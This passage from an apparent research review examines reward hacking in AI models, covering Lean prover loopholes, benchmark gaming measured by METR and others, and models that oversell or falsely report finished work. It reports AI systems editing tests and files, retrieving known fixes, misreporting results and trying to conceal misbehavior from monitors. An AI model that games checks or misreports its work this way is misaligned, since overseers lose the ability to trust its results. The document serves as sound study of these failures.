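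Baig and colleagues found two systematic errors in the models' judgments. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to focus on this.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This and its overall score imply that it scored only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, far worse than guessing. When the researchers hid the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs. A policy trained against such a judge might learn to write proposals that echo the question, though nobody has tested this.

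Models do much better at research when an experiment's result can be scored. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem (interval 1.15 to 4.37). These results aren't directly comparable with those for choosing between proposals, which is a different skill from designing experiments for a given problem. But a developer could train a model on problems like those in *TasteVal* against a measured result. For proposals, the best automatic grader in the *TASTE* experiments agreed with experts only 60% of the time, even on pairs selected for clarity.

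## Formal proof: very hard tasks with a strong checker

A formal proof can be as hard to write as a research proposal, but a computer can check it almost without error. In other kinds of work, including research proposals, grading tends to get less reliable as tasks get harder.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A theorem is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. People and models usually write a script of commands called tactics, such as "simplify this" or "apply that lemma", rather than building the object directly. Lean's front end runs the script and assembles the object. A small program called the kernel then works out the object's type by fixed rules and compares it with the theorem.

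If a faulty tactic builds an invalid proof object, the kernel rejects it, so only an error in the kernel can let a false proof through. The kernel checks every step of a proof, however long, whereas test suites tend to cover less of a program as it grows. According to Scientific American, certification in Lean all but guarantees that a proof is correct.

A grader built on Lean must still check for unproved assumptions. `sorry` fills a gap in an unfinished proof, normally with a warning, and an author can declare new axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, also recommend banning or restricting `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Bugs in compiled code have led to proofs of false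 statements.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is false in Lean, although it looks obviously true. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so when n = 0 the left side is 1.

### Open problems with machine-checked proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three parts each. OpenAI's model found a faster algorithm on 16 October and verified the proof in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean version proves a slightly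 weaker time bound than the paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis.

On 24 November, OpenAI published a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, and a limit on how fast any method can be. Kasanmascheff describes both in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. Andreas Maier (December 2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that the new method's operation count matches the limit at about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ in the standard linear-circuit model, and that the result has a machine-checked Lean proof.

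Earlier, in September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

Extreme difficulty need not make gaming more rewarding than honest work. If difficulty alone were enough, these problems should have been among the worst affected, because experts had failed to solve them for decades. In the inequality between gaming and honest work, the solve rate $s$ was tiny, but the chance $a$ that Lean accepts a fake was also close to zero, so faking a proof had almost no expected reward.

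The results are weaker evidence about training. For both the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, the model found the argument first and put it into Lean afterwards. Lean was the final check, but it may not have been the grader used in training. Nobody has reported how often these models tried to cheat, or what they would have done under a weaker checker.

A very hard task also needs a checker with almost no holes. Suppose honest attempts succeed once in 10,000 tries, 1% of attempts use an exploit, and the checker accepts the exploit 1% of the time. About half of all passes would then be fake. If the task's solve rate were 50%, the same exploit would account for about one pass in 5,000.

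### Proofs that the kernel never checked

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of theorem-proving models released in April 2025, used a loophole of this kind. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 problems that the 671-billion-parameter model could not, all from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The developers credited a technique involving cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets.

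Lean users noticed within a day that some of the published proofs established almost nothing. In a thread on the Lean community's forum, *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), they traced the problem to the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a lemma that would finish the proof and leaves a hidden `sorry` if it finds none.

In a follow-up thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) explains how the false proofs passed. When a proof combined `apply?` with a certain jump between types, which the cardinal-number lemmas could produce, Lean 4.9.0 gave no warning about the `sorry` and never stored the theorem or sent it to the kernel. DeepSeek had apparently relied on Lean's messages alone, so it counted these proofs as correct. Rute counts at least three false proofs, two for PutnamBench problems and one for miniF2F, an easier set of mostly school-level problems.

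In the first thread, one Lean expert objected to the term "soundness bug", which is reserved for errors in the kernel. The kernel had made no mistake, but a policy's grader is the whole process that turns its output into a reward, and that process was flawed. Listing the axioms would have exposed the fakes, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. Rute notes that lean4checker, a tool that rechecks stored theorems, would have missed them on its own, because no theorem had been stored.

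Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured the damage more systematically. They ran the 7-billion-parameter model on 659 PutnamBench problems, either sampling whole proofs or using a search that breaks each problem into subgoals. They listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled and removed the proofs that depended on a hidden `sorry`.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
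|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of attempts with whole-proof sampling added five solved problems, but only one was genuine. Each figure comes from a single run, and Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search method for the larger number of fakes it produced.

Vamshi and Yang found no false proofs by this model on miniF2F, where it solved about 75% of problems. On PutnamBench, it solved under 2% by whole-proof sampling after the audit. This fits the prediction that gaming rises with difficulty under a fixed grader, but the cardinal-number trick may just suit Putnam problems better. The model also had no successful fakes on two sets of physics problems, although it solved only about 12% to 36% of them. Vamshi and Yang suggest that it knew too little about formal physics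 to make the trick work.

Two other provers never got a false proof past the checker on any set. One of them, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, solved only 18 PutnamBench problems with 32 whole-proof attempts at each, so a hard task and a flawed checker weren't enough to produce false proofs that passed. It may never have found the trick, just as several of the coding models did not find exploits in training.

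False proofs also seem to be rare among the solutions that developers release for easier problems. *ProofGate* audited 635 released miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B and found no `sorry`. This appears to conflict with the false miniF2F proof that Rute reported, unless DeepSeek had corrected its files before the audit.

### Repairing the checker during training

A prover can also leave the kernel alone and change what surrounds the theorem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the share of passing proofs jumped around step 80. The grader checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem still had the right wording, but the model could edit everything else in the file. The model had learned to add commands and definitions that made the theorem easy to "prove".

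The developers wrote a stricter checker that analyses the structure of the whole file, then restarted training from step 80 with the repaired reward. They compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems.

| Check | Flawed reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The stricter checker also finds no cheating | 286 | 499 |

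This is good evidence for the prediction about grader strength, because both versions started from the same model and attempted the same problems. The stronger grader lowered the apparent success rate and raised the number of proofs that passed inspection. But 29% of the repaired model's apparent passes still failed the stricter check. The 499 may also be slightly too high because, as with the Qwen team's monitor, the model trained against the same checker that produced that number.

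### When the statement is wrong

Once developers have closed these holes, the main weak point is the theorem's statement. A wrong statement is like an incomplete rubric because even a perfect marker cannot correct it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 13 versions of five widely used sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which were backed by mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that contradict each other. These figures count a fault once for each version that contains it. Half of the proven faults (199) were unsound axioms or uses of `sorry` in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover. If a file already assumes a result, a model can pass by citing it.

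Faulty statements can make problems easier or harder. An early version of one combinatorics problem gave a self-contradictory description of the smallest period of a sequence, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Other faults make a theorem false and therefore unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such problems. Two provers had solved none of them before the correction. Afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two.

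In training, a false theorem would look like a very hard one, but a model could earn the reward for it only by exploiting a bug in the checker. False theorems could therefore mislead researchers about difficulty, just as the badly specified coding tasks could.

A model that passes the checker because the formal statement is wrong is not always gaming. Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. This was not gaming, because Aristotle proved the theorem it received. A model that writes both the statement and the proof has more opportunity to game, because it could choose a version that is easier to prove.

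Checking automatically that a formal statement matches the original problem is much harder than checking a proof. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find mismatches between informal problems and their Lean versions, it caught 91% of them, but only 24% of its warnings were right, and its accuracy was 54.6%. People therefore still have to read the statements, which is practical for one famous theorem but not for the many thousands that a training run might use. The 92 test problems came from sources with known errors, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such mismatches are.

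### Papers that differ from their Lean proofs

A related problem has come up with OpenAI's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two differ in places. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. They accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct, but the Lean proof does not establish that the paper's argument is correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

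Bastounis and colleagues show the cause with a school-level example. They gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, along with a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean would accept this proof, but its acceptance would not reveal the error in the original argument. Lean is therefore a strong checker of whether a theorem has been proved, but a very weak checker of whether an argument has been translated faithfully.

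OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication, published on 24 November, has a wider gap between what it claims and what Lean has checked. According to the paper, the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as $n^{9/4}$. As iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out, the Lean proof of the lower bound covers only methods that never divide, while the paper also allows division, so the general result still rests on the written argument. The paper also has a new lower bound for detecting duplicates in a list, which may be a major result itself. Two outside researchers spotted it, and Lean has not fully checked it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

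### Which problems reach Lean

The published successes are a selected sample. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. The failed attempts would be more informative about gaming, because they would show whether a model that cannot find a proof admits it, attacks the checker or quietly proves something easier. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a mathematics advisory panel set up by OpenAI has asked AI companies to publish Lean proofs and information about how they chose the problems.

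Few tasks can have a grader like this. Even in mathematics, many research arguments exist only in ordinary prose. When OpenAI released its attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Outside mathematics, a programmer could state the leap-year rule in Lean and prove that a calendar library follows it, but nobody knows how to write a theorem that is true exactly when an answer about warfarin is good medical advice.

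## What released models do on hard and hard-to-check work

Most work people give released models has no checker like Lean. Evaluators and users have recorded many cases of gaming on such work. Difficulty, the grader and the available exploits usually all change from task to task, so these records are better evidence that gaming happens than of why it happens.

A released model also gets no reward from an evaluator's score. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, treats gaming in its tests as a sign of what the model learned in training, where similar tasks carried a reward.

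### METR's record from 2025

In June 2025, METR reported that it had found OpenAI's o3 gaming the task in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set, it found gaming in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%).

METR suggests three reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, the model could read the entire scoring function, which made it easier to get around and may have led the model to think of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the model worked with different supporting software. Visible scoring code and greater difficulty should both increase gaming, but they changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

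METR also searched the two sets differently. On RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores, then read every run of any task where they had found gaming. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. METR compared the two methods on another model's RE-Bench runs. Together the methods found five cases of gaming, of which the language model caught four and the search for high scores caught three. Neither method is thorough, but a difference of this size would not produce a gap of more than forty to one between the two sets.

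Gaming was concentrated in a few tasks within each set. All 39 RE-Bench cases came from three tasks, and METR found none in the 55 runs on the other tasks. On one of the three, o3 gamed all 21 runs. All eight HCAST cases came from two groups of tasks, which had 24 runs in total. Whether a task has an easy exploit may therefore matter as much as how difficult it is, although METR read the runs on the three RE-Bench tasks more closely than the rest.

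Instructions made little difference on the task that o3 always gamed. In a separate test with 20 runs per prompt, o3 planned to game the task in 80% of runs with both the original prompt and one that added "Please do not cheat", and in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. By contrast, adding one sentence nearly eliminated gaming by Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Ghosh's later tests.

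Confusion about what the user wanted does not explain all of o3's behavior. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and all ten answers were "no". On some other tasks, though, it consistently answered that its exploit was what the user wanted.

People attempted the same tasks and were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one person who gamed a task the way the models did. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but METR rarely saw this. An incentive to game therefore doesn't lead everyone who faces it to do so.

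### Longer tasks in 2026

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, which METR helped develop, requires a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly. The hardest tasks would probably take a human engineer months. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of the tasks in about 80% of its attempts.

The figure counts attempts at gaming, whether or not they succeeded. There is no comparable figure for easier tasks with the same opportunities, so it doesn't show how much difficulty contributed. Epoch AI designed the released version of the tasks to resist cheating, with no internet access and with hidden tests. Under those conditions, the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.7, rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours and failed only one of 2,001 tests. Some of these tasks could therefore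 be done without cheating, at least by a slightly stronger model.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had evaluated with its standard supporting software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the gamed attempts:

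| Treatment of gamed attempts | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 | Outside the reliable range |

After METR discarded the gamed attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks, so the model must have gamed every attempt at them. We would expect this if gaming rises with difficulty. But long tasks may also have more flaws to exploit, and METR doesn't report how the rate of gaming changed with task length.

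METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the published account because METR had received confidential information, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Looking up the answer

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so a model with internet access can look for the fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8, run at its highest effort setting on the software repairs in SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model read 731 attempts without knowing which had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

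Cursor then reran the tasks with the project's history removed and internet access restricted to package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The drop is much smaller than the amount of retrieval. If the 63% applies to the whole score of 87.1%, retrieval produced about 55 points, but blocking it removed only 14. So about three quarters of the retrieved passes were probably on tasks that Opus 4.8 could have solved by itself. Copying a published fix takes little work and passes nearly every time, so gaming can be the better option even on tasks the model usually solves.

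The drop in score is also a poor measure of how often a model looks up answers. Suppose two models each look up a fix on 60% of tasks, and those fixes pass 95% of the time. If one model can solve 75% of the tasks without looking up fixes and the other 55%, looking them up adds 12 points to the first model's score and 24 to the second's. Composer's larger drop might mean only that it had more to gain from looking up fixes.

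Whether retrieval counts as gaming depends on what the model was allowed to do. Programmers often search for existing fixes, and Jain accepts that some evaluations should let models do the same. NIST, the US standards institute, defines cheating in an evaluation by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model understood or broke a rule. That definition suits a benchmark, because a retrieved fix spoils the score whatever the model's reasons were. But a count of cases under this definition is weak evidence about the model's willingness to cheat.

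The prompts mattered here too. Models tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

### Where one user found the problems

Benchmarks mostly cover work that a program can score. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes work that is harder to score. The account is based mainly on Greenblatt's own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often as agents that ran for a long time without supervision.

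The models often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and reported that they had finished. Greenblatt saw this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, fell outside ordinary software engineering, or were hard to check with a program. Outright cheating was most common on very hard tasks with no clean automatic score, especially when the cheat resembled a legitimate step that the instructions did not rule out, such as simulating one part of a system while building another. On some groups of tasks with all these features, the models cheated in well over half of the attempts.

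In one example, Greenblatt wanted to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on something else while it waits. Opus 4.5 wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they checked had changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it hadn't.

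Greenblatt often got such admissions by asking. The models could therefore probably tell that their work was incomplete, although a direct question may also prompt a check that the model had not made before. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the behavior comes from a lack of skill, but doesn't think the models were pursuing a hidden plan. Greenblatt proposes describing the behavior as "apparent-success-seeking", a collection of habits that make work look successful.

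Models developed these habits because training rewarded them. When nobody can easily check a task, its grader has to rely partly on how the work looks. Suppose that one part of a task is tricky and the model gets it right half the time. The grader sees every failed attempt but only one missing part in four, and takes off 3 points for each one it sees. The model then loses 1.5 points on average if it tries, and 0.75 if it leaves the part out without mentioning it. Greenblatt's models tended to skip the parts that were tricky and hard to check. Training could also have taught models to stop early, if it penalised long attempts or cut them off before they finished.

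This agrees with the training runs on rubric graders, where policies earned undeserved credit for vague or partial answers. It is still an inference from finished models, because Greenblatt did not observe their training.

Asking a second model to review the work helped only partly. Reviewers sometimes accepted misleading reports, even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the kind of cheating the reports concealed. Attempts that involved cheating could look better to a reviewer while achieving less. Greenblatt also saw more cheating after running several attempts and keeping the best one, as one would expect if the choice favors whatever the reviewer rates highly.

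Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that by April 2027 these problems will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. These forecasts are for tasks as hard for the new models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and about as hard to check. Greenblatt thinks similar behavior will very likely persist on work whose quality even experts disagree about.

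Greenblatt's account is one person's experience and contains few counts, so it cannot establish how common these problems are. Greenblatt chose unusually hard work, which makes the problems more frequent and easier to notice, and expects to see much less of them in closely supervised programming. Other people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was also less competent on loosely specified tasks. The account also predates several newer Anthropic models.

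A broader sample shows that other users encounter this behavior too. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organisation, examined real coding sessions and found high rates of overselling and of attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Sorting such sessions by difficulty would test Greenblatt's observation about where the problems cluster.

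### Whether stronger models game less

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming puzzles. Each agent could read and edit the script that ran the tests, along with some of the tests themselves. The researchers used held-out tests, a check for edited files and language-model judges to look for gaming, and reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

Gaming was rare on the 145 puzzles with sound tests. Gabor and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in its developer's own coding tool. In 435 attempts, the agents gamed the tests five times and submitted an honest but wrong program 136 times, though they could have edited the tests in all of those 136. Something other than a lack of incentive held them back, perhaps a disposition against cheating. The researchers also suggest that the ten-minute limit may have left the agents too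 little time to realise they were stuck.

On another 30 of the 145 puzzles, Sonnet 4 wrote programs that solved part of the problem and guessed the rest, for example by returning 0 for every large input because 0 was usually right. Gabor and colleagues classify these programs as undesirable but not as gaming. Including them would raise Sonnet 4's gaming rate from about 2% to 23%, so a comparison between models can depend heavily on what researchers count as gaming.

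Nine other puzzles had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem. The three agents stored answers to specific tests in 9 of their 27 attempts at these puzzles. These cases are weak evidence about difficulty for the same reason as the cases in *ImpossibleBench*.

Gabor and colleagues later tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with the same supporting software. Across all developers, gaming showed no clear trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, it fell as the models became more capable. The researchers warn that these models also solved more of the puzzles, so they may still game tasks harder than any in the benchmark.

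A low gaming rate on one benchmark can reveal little about how a model behaves on another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested the more recent models Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. All four gamed at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* tasks they attempted, but between 78% and 100% of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. The contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench* may account for part of this difference, but the high rates show that these models had not stopped gaming.

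The paper's own benchmark adds a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. A program records whether the agent opens these files. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them on 34.5% of tasks and GLM-5.2 on 44.9%. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced the rates to 15.9% and 25.0%. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four models on this benchmark and the lowest on *ImpossibleBench*, so how much a model games compared with others depends on the benchmark.

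Under the general warning, the agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues measured difficulty by how long models took, which is a rough measure because agents also have more time to look around on a slow task. But in half of the attempts where an agent opened the files, it first did so in the first quarter of the attempt. Many seem to have opened them while exploring, before they had much chance to get stuck.

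The trends in other studies point in different directions:

| Source | Tasks | Gaming as models get stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | Puzzles with editable tests | Falls among Anthropic's reasoning models, no clear trend overall |
| Zhao and colleagues | Programs built from specifications | The gap between visible and held-out tests shrinks but never closes |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Tasks with no honest solution | Rises, except among Claude models |
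| Jain | Repairs with published fixes | Rises among Claude models, with less of a pattern among GPT models |
| METR | Software tasks, some very long | Highest in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models tested |

Some of the disagreement arises because greater ability has different effects on different tasks. More capable models can honestly solve more puzzles and write more programs from specifications, so they have less reason to game. Greater ability can't raise the solve rate on tasks with no honest solution. When a repair has a published fix, greater ability helps a model find that fix as well as solve the task. Training choices must also matter, since Claude models depart from the general trend in *ImpossibleBench*.

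### How gaming can fall and stay the same

A model's measured rate of gaming can fall even if its habits stay the same. Suppose a model games 30% of its attempts at tasks it can hardly ever solve and never games other tasks. On a benchmark where 40 of 100 tasks are that hard for it, it games 12% of attempts. If only 5 of the tasks are that hard for a stronger model with the same habits, the stronger model games 1.5%. If people then give the stronger model harder work, and 40% of that work is tasks it can hardly ever solve, its rate is 12% again.

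Users probably do shift to harder work in this way. Greenblatt saw far more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but started giving the models harder tasks around the time Opus 4.6 came out. Redwood Research's post therefore argues that a fixed set of tasks can't show whether a new model is better behaved. The same mechanism could explain why models that rarely gamed Thaman's standard tasks gamed a few of the hard ones.

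A real change in disposition would lower the rate of gaming on tasks that the old and new models find equally hard. To measure this, researchers would run each model many times in an environment without exploits and record its honest solve rate on every task. They would then give every model access to the same exploits and compare gaming on tasks with similar honest solve rates, say between 10% and 30%. The newer model would game less in this range if it had a stronger disposition against cheating, and at about the same rate as the older model if gaming had only moved to harder tasks.

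Researchers could use Gui's method to find suitable tasks for each model by choosing those whose results vary between repeated attempts. They would also have to remove broken tasks, use the same prompts and supporting software for every model, and check that the exploits were equally easy to find and equally likely to pass at every difficulty level.

Cursor's results allow a rough version of this comparison. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another set of software repairs, several combinations of model and effort setting scored between 74% and 77% when Cursor blocked access to the fixes, so the tasks were about equally hard for them. Opening access added 0.3 and 0.9 points at two settings of Opus 4.6, 1.6 points for Opus 4.7 and 5.2 points for Opus 4.8. Average difficulty can't explain the newer models' larger gains, so they were either more inclined to look for fixes or better at finding them.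 Differences of a point or two may be chance, and the comparison covers only one kind of exploit.

Tasks with no honest solution help compare models' disposition to game, because every model has a solve rate of zero on them. Redwood Research's post cites Anthropic's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6. Anthropic described it as its best-aligned model so far, but it gamed about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

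Later Claude models may game the reward less. Opus 5 gamed at least 78% of impossible tasks in Roth and colleagues' test, while Opus 5.5 gamed rarely in Ghosh's tests and never in Ozer and Nti's. But the tasks and prompts differed, and changing the prompt alone can have an effect this large. Running both models on the same tasks with the same prompt would show whether the drop is real.

A falling rate could also mean that models have become better at hiding their gaming. METR warned in 2025 that penalizing models for gaming that developers can detect might teach them to game in subtler ways. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible problems. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which a model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

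Planting files and automatically recording access to them would reduce this problem, but would miss any exploit the researchers had not planted. Distinguishing a 12% gaming rate from a 6% rate would take about 350 attempts per model, which is manageable. The attempts would need to be spread over enough tasks that a few unusual ones could not skew the result. Roth and colleagues ran about 445 attempts per model for roughly $2,500 in total, although only some of their tasks would fall in the right range of difficulty.
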